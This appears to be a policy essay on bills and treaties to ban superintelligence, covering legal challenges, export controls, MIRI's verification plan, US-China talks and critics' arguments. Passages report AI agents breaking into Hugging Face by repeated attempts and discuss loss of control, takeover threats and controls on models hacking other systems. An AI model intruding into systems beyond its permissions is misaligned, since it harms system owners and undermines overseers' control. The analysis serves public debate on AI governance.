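Challengers' best argument against the bill as it stands would be that it is too vague. A criminal law must give people fair notice of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people whose earlier crimes had involved a serious potential risk of injury, because judges had no reliable way to estimate the risk. The bill, as quoted in Reason, describes a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, so judges would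 have to estimate something even more speculative. The listed traits, particularly unauthorised cyberattacks, are easier to defend, so a court might strike out the general phrase and keep the list.

Congress could remove much of the problem by having the department test a system first and, if the ban covers it, order the company in writing to stop. The department would then prosecute only people who ignored the order. A secret project would never receive an order, but prosecutors could still charge its leaders with exceeding the compute threshold or failing to register their chips, and both rules are clear.

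Free speech would be a stronger argument against limits on publishing than against limits on training. Federal appeals courts decided in 2000 and 2001 that the First Amendment protects computer code, since programmers use it to communicate ideas, but they also accepted that the government can regulate what code does when it runs. In the 2001 case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the court upheld an order against a website that offered a program for unlocking DVDs. A rule against training above a certain size regulates what computers do, so it would probably survive if the government showed an important reason for it and did not restrict much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a model's weights, which no human can read, count as speech. A ban on publishing a scientific paper restricts speech much more directly, and courts very rarely let the government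 stop publication in advance.

Companies would also demand compensation for models they could no longer use. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property, but courts have often let it forbid a dangerous use without paying. Kansas did not have to pay a brewer in 1887, although its ban on beer had left his brewery almost worthless. In a closer parallel, *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down privately owned cedar trees that carried a disease threatening apple orchards, without paying for the trees' value. A government that destroyed a dangerous model could rely on that decision.

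The government would face more legal trouble if it kept a seized model for its own use. The Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property in 1984, and in 2015 it decided that taking part of a farmer's raisin crop required payment, just as taking land would. An agency that seized the weights of a lawful model and handed them to the army would therefore probably have to pay for them. Compensation for a leading model would be very expensive, which gives Congress a reason to require by law that officials use seized weights only for testing and then destroy them.

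## Would a national ban only move the work abroad?

An American ban would probably delay superintelligence but could not prevent it unless other countries stopped too. Scher and colleagues, MIRI researchers who want a worldwide ban, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they think the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

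Critics of a national ban argue that someone else would build the dangerous system anyway, and that the country that stopped would lose its lead, along with the wealth, military strength and influence that come with it. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) responded to the announcement of the Sanders and Casar bill by arguing that a ban would sacrifice American innovation and competitiveness.

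Losing the lead matters much more if someone can control a superintelligence, because whoever builds the first one could then gain enormous power. An American who distrusts the Chinese government would have a good reason to want America to build it first. If nobody can control it, the country that builds it suffers along with everyone else, and a country that drops out gives up only the benefits of the weaker systems it would have built on the way. But the other objection still holds, because a ban in one country doesn't protect its people from what others build.

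### How far behind are the others?

The six-month estimate is for reaching the present American level, and it is unclear how far superintelligence is beyond that. How long a ban delays superintelligence therefore depends on how fast developers abroad progress after American companies stop. Suppose American companies are three years from superintelligence and Chinese companies are six months behind them. If the Chinese companies then progress as fast as the American companies would have, the ban delays superintelligence by six months. At 80 per cent of that speed the delay is about 1.4 years, and at half the speed it is four years.

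Epoch AI has estimated that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Following is easier than leading, though, because a follower can see which methods worked, avoid expensive failures, and copy. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. After an American ban, Chinese companies would have no newer American models to learn from. This would probably slow them down, but it would not stop them, given the discoveries DeepSeek has made on its own.

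Chinese AI companies depend heavily on foreign hardware. Nvidia designs its chips in California, and most of them come from factories in Taiwan, which use machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. China can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, so its own chips are weaker and scarcer than Nvidia's. In a 2025 survey of large AI computing clusters, Epoch found that about three-quarters of the computing power was in the United States and about 15 per cent was in China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

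An American ban with tight export controls could therefore gain much more than six months. Without those controls it might gain less, because American companies that could no longer train large models would have good reason to sell or rent their chips to foreigners who could.

The companies would find it hard to leave. Their largest data centres draw hundreds of megawatts, and the companies would need the government's permission to ship restricted chips to many countries. Researchers can move more easily. In 1955 the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist it suspected of communism, and he went on to lead China's missile programme. A government can discourage such moves to some extent. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from helping to make advanced chips in China without a licence, and several firms withdrew their American engineers within days.

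Britain has less to lose from acting alone but would also achieve less. Its leading laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company that could move the work to California, so a British ban would barely delay superintelligence unless it persuaded other countries to follow.

### Chips as a bargaining tool

The sponsors of both bills accept that a national ban is not enough. ControlAI's draft would require the British government to hold regular talks on a worldwide ban. According to Sanders and Casar, their bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use measures such as export controls to stop anyone from developing superintelligence. In the release preserved by Orlando Advocate, Casar said the aim was for "no one, anywhere" to build AI too powerful for humans to control.

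A president who disliked this plan could largely ignore its call for negotiations with other countries, because the American constitution gives the president the power to conduct them. The Supreme Court wrote in 1936 that Congress is powerless to intrude on such negotiations. But Congress has firm authority over exports, so the plan's controls on chip exports are more dependable than the negotiations.

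American policy on chip exports has changed direction repeatedly. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. If each performed like an H100, together they could train a model the size of Grok 4 in about 16 days. None had shipped by 11 May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

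On 16 November the department instead restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese developers had been renting in overseas data centres. Experts quoted in WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop* (2026) think this closed a loophole that had given China access to billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's best chips. A week later the department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company suspected of smuggling, and six other Southeast Asian companies. The updated AI OVERWATCH Act, parts of which may go into the annual defence bill, would permanently ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China.

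A permanent ban on chip sales would slow China down, but it would be poor leverage because China could not regain access by agreeing to anything. Sanders's data-centre bill is better designed. It would restrict exports of advanced chips to any country without laws that protect people from AI's dangers, so a government could regain access by passing such laws. But the bill also requires protection for workers, so a country could ban superintelligence and still not qualify.

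Using leverage over chips also weakens it, because every new restriction gives China another reason to build its own chip industry. In 2025 Chinese officials were already telling companies to avoid some Nvidia products. The United States needs Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan to cooperate, and they would probably be more willing if it followed the same rule at home.

### At once, or only when others join?

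Both bills would impose their bans whether or not other countries did the same. The best argument for going first is that it would make a country's call for a wider slowdown more credible. The Global Times could not so easily dismiss the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI if it came from a country that had already stopped its own companies.

In arms control, one country's decision to stop first has had mixed results. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and the treaty banning them opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its tests in February 1987.

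A ban that waits for every country to join can be delayed for decades. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and 30 years later it is still not in force. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer set a more practical threshold. It required ratification by 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption, and it took effect in less than 16 months. An AI treaty could similarly take effect once it covered, say, 85 per cent of the world's advanced chips. On Epoch's 2025 figures, the United States and China could reach that threshold together, but it could not be reached without both of them.

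Congress could also start the parts of the American bill at different times. The country would lose little by banning superintelligence while nobody can build it, so that ban could begin at once. The pause on large models would start to shrink the American lead on its first day, so Congress could let it lapse after a year unless China had adopted a similar limit. That would give Beijing a reason to negotiate, though Chinese companies would gain a year on American ones if Beijing refused.

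Andrea Miotti of ControlAI wants countries to ban superintelligence at home and then make bilateral agreements. He would enforce the agreements through Western control over chips and "credible deterrence", but doesn't specify what the coalition would threaten to do.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's technical governance team published the most detailed answer in November 2025, including the full text of a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. The researchers think the two could get nearly all other countries to join by offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and by sanctioning those that still refused.

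The plan's ban on training runs above 10^24 operations is strict partly because the researchers expect developers to get more out of the same amount of computing by the time an agreement takes effect. To enforce it, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, informants and short-notice inspections, while the coalition tracked new ones from the few factories that make them. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously, they would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which a developer needs approval, but about five years to reach the ban's limit of 10^24. A small group using unmonitored chips could therefore easily break the approval rule, but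 would find it much harder to break the ban.

Scher and colleagues reject the cheaper option of tracking only new chips. New chips will soon far outnumber the old ones, but the old ones could still be enough for a secret project, which needs a certain number of chips regardless of their share of the world's supply. They also reject relying on owners to register their chips voluntarily, because each government would assume that the other was hiding some of its chips.

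Inspectors would check whether the chips in monitored facilities were running existing models or training new ones. They would need constant physical access at first, while the coalition developed tamper-resistant devices on the chips that could do some of this checking.

Limits on research are the most intrusive part. The researchers cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given ability about sevenfold, or roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another such invention could undermine the limits with little warning. They believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. In training runs that needed approval, developers could use only methods the coalition already knew, so an unfamiliar method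 would be a sign of forbidden research.

Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, members could disrupt the work by "other means at their disposal", which is broad enough to include cyberattacks and air strikes. Such attacks have precedents, including Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but Iraq could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The same threat against Russia or North Korea, which have nuclear weapons, would be either empty or extremely dangerous.

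### What its authors concede

The researchers acknowledge that under their proposal the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might leak commercial or military secrets, and companies and financial markets would lose money. They also acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. So they suggest starting with measures to build trust and share information, and adding the limits later.

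The researchers consider the plan technically sufficient if countries adopt it now, but they are less confident about later. The training limits would not directly restrict the growing use of computation at run time. Governments may also start building large secret data centres, which the researchers think probably don't exist yet.

Because the plan leaves existing chips in use, a country that abandoned the agreement could resume training quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories might give other countries a decade or more to react, but people would lose much of the AI they already use. The researchers chose to keep the chips and rely on verification and a strong will to enforce the rules, but they admit it is hard to predict whether this would work.

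Suspicion could also break the agreement even if nobody cheats. Scher and colleagues warn that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A false report of cheating could restart the race, so inspectors would have to be good at confirming compliance as well as detecting violations.

### Would the enforcers become too powerful?

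An organisation able to enforce all this would itself be dangerous. It would know where most of the world's AI chips are, decide who may train a large model and track the leading researchers. Under MIRI's plan, two governments would run it at first, and either could be tempted to use it against dissidents or foreign competitors. This danger is a worldwide version of Dean Ball's worry that exempting one approved group from a ban would give that group a monopoly.

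The MIRI researchers reply that the present course is worse, because if a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a strong reply to anyone who favours an unrestricted race, but a weaker one to supporters of licensing or pacing, who also want to restrain the companies but would not need to monitor every researcher and clusters as small as 17 chips.

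The researchers also argue that governments already do similar things, such as inspecting nuclear sites and restricting the publication of nuclear research. One of their examples, the American government's extensive surveillance, including of its own people, will not reassure many readers. Inspectors have also abused their position. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that their spies had worked undercover among United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq. As safeguards, the researchers sensibly suggest control by several countries, narrowly defined powers and openness about how officials use them, but a council of two countries hardly counts as several.

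Miotti would avoid the problem by having no global regulator. Each country would enforce its own ban, and the others would check on it. That would spread power more widely, but countries would have to rely more on spying, and a small country could not check on China.

The greatest danger would probably come when the ban ended. One of MIRI's possible conditions for lifting it is a cautious development project under global monitoring. Whoever ran this project might end up controlling a superintelligence, while the inspectors would only stop others from building one. The rules for choosing and removing the project's managers would therefore matter more than the inspectors' powers. Countries might find these rules easier to agree on before anyone knows who will be in a position to run the project.

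### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but not to limit what anyone builds. The agreement appears in official texts from Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September 2026, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text has "AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the American title does not mean the talks are about superintelligence in the usual sense. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but did not adopt it.

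InfoCom noted that the White House had not explained when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger to be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. He told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. A domestic reporting law would therefore help diplomacy even without a ban. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. In his view, cooperation is harder because China, though behind the United States, is close enough to believe it can catch up.

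In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. There is no known report that the round of talks planned for November took place.

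Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He did not propose a ban, and a superintelligence that obeyed the Chinese government would still be under human control.

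At the same summit, Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. His position and Xi's may be closer than the contrast drawn in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) suggests. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports that Trump also told Xi he wanted more cooperation on AI. Trump could consistently reject a worldwide regulator and still make a deal with China alone. MIRI's plan also starts with the United States and China.

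Chips are the most obvious obstacle to an agreement with China. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the American rule of 16 November, issued three days before Trump and Xi met. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the meeting left the dispute unresolved and that the two would probably meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Export controls are the United States' best tool for slowing Chinese AI, but they also make China less willing to sign an agreement. An American negotiator would eventually have to offer to relax some of them in return for limits that both countries could verify.

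## Who else supports or opposes a ban, and on what grounds?

No leading AI company supports a ban on superintelligence, and President Trump has promised to encourage AI rather than restrain it. Outside the campaign groups, some religious leaders, a teachers' union and an environmental organisation support a ban, though not all of them give human extinction as their main reason. The most serious critics of a ban argue that it would prohibit something imaginary, that society can adapt to AI as it did to electricity, or that delaying AI would lead to deaths.

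### The AI companies

OpenAI's leaders changed their position substantially in 2026 but did not call for a ban. In June 2025 Sam Altman wrote that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company". On 30 November 2026 he and Greg Brockman called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes their reason: even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Stephen Fry gave much the same reason for signing the October 2025 statement. A limit on how far AI may surpass people would still let companies build systems somewhat better than people, which the Sanders bill would forbid.

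Anthropic has also moved towards stricter rules. In September it was still offering Congress a draft bill that would require a judge's approval to block a model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, called it a very bad sign that the company would offer such terms so late. By 30 November Dario Amodei was asking for the government to have the power to halt development.

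Amodei still opposes a ban. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop," he wrote, according to Common Dreams. That promise leaves the decision with Anthropic, which the bill's sponsors object to.

The companies also have a financial interest in avoiding a ban. Anthropic's initial public offering in November was the largest in history. Its leaked prospectus set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). A ban would destroy much of that value. This is a reason to give more weight to people with less money at stake, though it doesn't refute Amodei's arguments.

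Other companies have said less about limits. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that "developing superintelligence is now in sight" and promised a personal version for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that Google joined Anthropic and OpenAI in welcoming Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary testing, which Anthropic called "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI".

The industry has also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It supports candidates from both parties who prefer light national rules to separate state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Public First Action has no connection with the London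 pollster Public First. Neither Leading the Future nor Public First Action is known to have campaigned for a ban.

### The White House and its accord

In his speech to the United Nations on 22 September 2026, Trump said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Kovac, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, 2026). He promised to encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". He uses "superintelligence" as a new name for all AI, so the remark is poor evidence that he wants machines that surpass people, though much better evidence that he opposes new restrictions.

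Trump argued that the people warning about AI had also warned about climate change and had been wrong. This comparison fails even if some climate predictions were exaggerated, because the heads of the companies building AI have also warned about it. He conceded that "we have to be careful", and according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*, he had said earlier that the Justice Department could monitor the technology if necessary. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for international safeguards at the same meeting. More than 20 countries, not including the United States or China, had recently signed a call for advanced AI to stay under human direction.

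A week later, on 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six as Amodei, Brockman, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

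Each company promised four layers of control:

1. It will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team will check that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check them too.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

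The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", is voluntary and sets no limit on what a company may build. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose an evaluator and largely decide what counts as passing. The accord's most useful promise is that outsiders will check the controls during training as well as after release.

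The signatories disagreed about what should come next. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks seemed to treat it as sufficient, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

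On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. He also asked Congress to write the new name into law. The Sanders bill has its own definition of superintelligence, so the renaming would not change what the bill forbids. But the renaming could still hurt the campaign for a ban, because voters who get used to the new name might take "ban superintelligence" to mean banning all AI.

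### Republicans who want restraint

Some Republicans disagree with their president. Senator Josh Hawley, who co-sponsored the testing bill with Richard Blumenthal, told a conservative conference in September 2025 that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". Wiblin also names Senators John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as leaders of the push for action on AI. Blackburn led the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Sanders attended a conference on AI with Steve Bannon and other Republicans the week before he introduced his bill, according to the Los Angeles Times.

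The number of such Republicans matters because of Trump's veto. Wiblin reports that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if all of them voted to override a veto, they would need up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. The three senators who want action on AI are far fewer than 11, and none is known to support the Sanders bill. Wiblin thinks another shock at least as alarming as the Hugging Face attack would probably have to come first.

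### Unions, churches and other groups

The AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 American unions, wants rules for employers more than limits on what companies build. On 28 April 2026 its president, Liz Shuler, called AI "a right now issue" and said that labour was "not anti-technology" but "anti-greed". Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026) lists her demands, which include limits on surveillance and a say for workers. According to Futurism's *Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs*, she had also appeared with Sanders as he renewed his call for a pause on AI development, and had called the race to advance AI without guardrails "reckless and dangerous". But when Mueller, in *AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake*, suggested that she would not support a moratorium on data centres, she answered "No".

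Her members are divided on that question. Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* reports that National Nurses United and the Association of Flight Attendants support Sanders's data-centre bill. Jamie Brown of the nurses' union called the boom in data centres a crisis for public health, the environment and workers' rights. The electricians' union opposes any ban on building data centres because "these bans would eliminate good-paying union jobs". Its members would lose much less from a ban limited to superintelligence, since companies would still need data centres for other AI. The union might therefore be easier to persuade to support such a ban than Sanders's earlier bill.

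The American Federation of Teachers gives reasons closest to the campaigners' own. It supports the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which includes a conditional prohibition on superintelligence. VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’* quotes the union's president, Randi Weingarten, as saying that warnings of human extinction are "no longer the stuff of science fiction". The union took this position despite funding from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which Futurism puts at $23 million.

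Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, bases its petition for a ban, *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, on the risk of human extinction rather than on AI's use of water and electricity. The petition cites scientists who put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity above 10 per cent.

Religious bodies have mostly asked for restraint in general terms. In June 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, urged leaders to develop and regulate AI with "the utmost care and discernment". The Vatican document *Antiqua et Nova*, published in January 2025, argued that AI should complement human intelligence rather than replace it. Neither called for a ban on superintelligence. Two evangelical pastors, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, went further in a May 2025 letter to Trump, which supported AI that cures diseases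 but opposed machines smarter than humans that nobody can control.

American civil-liberties groups have concentrated on other questions. In 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the freeze on state AI laws, partly because it wants protection from discrimination by algorithms, but it has no known position on either superintelligence bill. Free-market groups are openly critical. In Reason, Del Schlangen mocked the idea that saving humanity "naturally, requires creating a new Cabinet department". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argued in 2023 that global controls on AI would themselves be dangerous, and preferred flexible standards to bans.

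### "It is science fiction, and it helps the companies"

Some critics argue that superintelligence may never exist and that talk of banning it distracts people from harms that AI already does. Some of them also call warnings of extinction a form of advertising, a criticism Axios noted when Sanders announced his bill. They argue that a company that claims its product could end the world is also claiming that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

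Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded in March 2023 to the letter calling for a six-month pause. They agreed with several of its recommendations, such as watermarks for AI-generated material, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They called it dangerous to be distracted by "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" and wanted regulators to address the exploitation of workers, data theft and the concentration of power. Gebru opposes the attempt to build AGI at least as firmly as most of the letter's signatories, but she would not join a campaign framed around extinction.

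Others who doubt the predictions have supported restraint for their own reasons. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus did not think AGI was close, but he signed the 2023 letter because he was worried about unreliable AI that millions of people already used. Moore and Bannon also had reasons other than extinction for signing the 2025 statement. A coalition can therefore be much broader than the group that expects extinction, but its members may disagree once Congress has to decide which systems the law covers.

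There is good experimental evidence on the claim that warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested it in three survey experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI catastrophe, and others read about present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which they still found more pressing. The experiments measured only readers' concerns, though. Legislators could still be distracted, because a committee working on the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has less time for other bills, such as one on privacy.

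The claim about hype explains why a company might issue warnings, but not why it would want a ban. A law that stopped OpenAI from selling its best model would cost the company a lot of revenue. The claim also doesn't explain why scientists with no shares in any AI company agree with the warnings.

If superintelligence turns out to be impossible, a ban on superintelligence alone would have almost no downside, because it would forbid something nobody could have built. This is the best reply to the objection that superintelligence is speculative, but it applies only to a narrow ban. The Sanders bill's pause and its ban on precursors would have large downsides even if superintelligence never arrived.

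### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world as electricity did, profoundly but over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt those products. Adoption is slow, especially where mistakes can kill, because organisations have to retrain staff, change how they work and satisfy regulators. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings.

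They also distinguish capability from power. A system can be very good at many tasks without controlling anything important, and people can keep it that way by limiting its permissions, monitoring it and building in safeguards against failure. They doubt that intelligence alone would let a machine overcome such limits.

From this they conclude that governments should build resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, instead of trying to keep most people from getting powerful AI. For example, they would fight AI-written phishing mainly with better email filters and browser warnings, because a model asked to write an email can't determine whether the sender is honest. They argue that restricting AI to a few approved developers would concentrate power and leave society relying on those developers never to fail. They also favor resilience because it would help whether AI advances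 quickly or slowly.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a 2026 paper they wrote with four colleagues, adds some support. It tested 14 models and found that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. A business may reasonably refuse to depend on an agent that completes a task one day and fails at it the next. But unreliability slows sales much more than it prevents accidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without needing to be reliable, because they could keep trying until something worked.

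That attack also exposes the weakest point in the argument about slow adoption, which is that a company can use a model for its own research on the day it finishes training it, without waiting for hospitals or banks to buy it. METR's study of Anthropic partly supports both sides, because it found a substantial speed-up that was still far smaller than employees' own estimates implied. Bottlenecks of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor describe may therefore exist inside laboratories too.

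Resilience also depends on surviving the first failure. People can recover from a wave of phishing and learn from it, but they can't recover from losing control of a system that disables the institutions meant to respond. Supporters of a ban can accept almost all of the resilience programme and still want a limit to prevent that loss of control.

The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published an article in *Asterisk* with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect very rapid progress. Both sides agreed that a strong enough AGI, if developers built and deployed it soon, would not be a normal technology, and that governments should watch for a secret burst of AI self-improvement. They still disagree about how likely this is, and about whether a ban would do more harm than the danger it is meant to prevent.

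### Cures and growth

A ban could also cause deaths by delaying medical discoveries. Marc Andreessen wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Amodei predicted in 2024 that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

Supporters of a ban usually reply that narrow tools can deliver the cures. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and is far from superintelligent. The reply is only partly convincing, because Amodei was describing a system smarter than Nobel laureates in most relevant fields, and the Sanders bill would forbid such a system. If he is right, narrow tools would bring some of the benefits, but much more slowly.

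The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to popularise concern about the technology, argued in 2026 that, for people already living, even a high chance of catastrophe may be worth accepting. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will eventually die without radical advances in medicine.

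A simplified calculation in the same spirit shows what a ban would have to achieve. Let p be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone if companies build it now, q the chance if they build it after a ban of n years, and d the share of people who die each year, about 0.75 per cent worldwide. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would immediately end death from disease and ageing. Waiting then saves more of the people alive today if

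q < 1 − (1 − p) ÷ (1 − d)^n

The table takes an invented starting risk of 20 per cent.

| Length of ban | Share of people alive today who die before it ends | Risk must fall from 20% to below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.5% | 18.8% |
| 5 years | 3.7% | 16.9% |
| 10 years | 7.3% | 13.7% |
| 20 years | 14.0% | 7.0% |
| 30 years | 20.2% | No reduction is enough |

A ban of a few years would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk only slightly, even under assumptions that favor speed. New treatments would need trials and factories, so fewer people would die because of a delay than the table assumes. A 30-year ban fails the test because too many people would die while waiting. But the test leaves out people not yet born. Extinction would prevent all future lives, while a delay would only postpone the benefits for later generations, so anyone who gives those generations much weight should accept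 a far longer ban for a much smaller reduction in risk.

If a ban cut economic growth from 3 to 2 per cent a year, the economy would be about 9 per cent smaller after ten years than without one. That is a heavy loss, and some of it would fall on poor people, but a country can recover from it.

The objection is therefore much stronger against a permanent ban than against a conditional one. Under the Sanders bill, even if researchers found a reliable way to control superintelligence, people waiting for cures would need a later Congress to repeal the ban.
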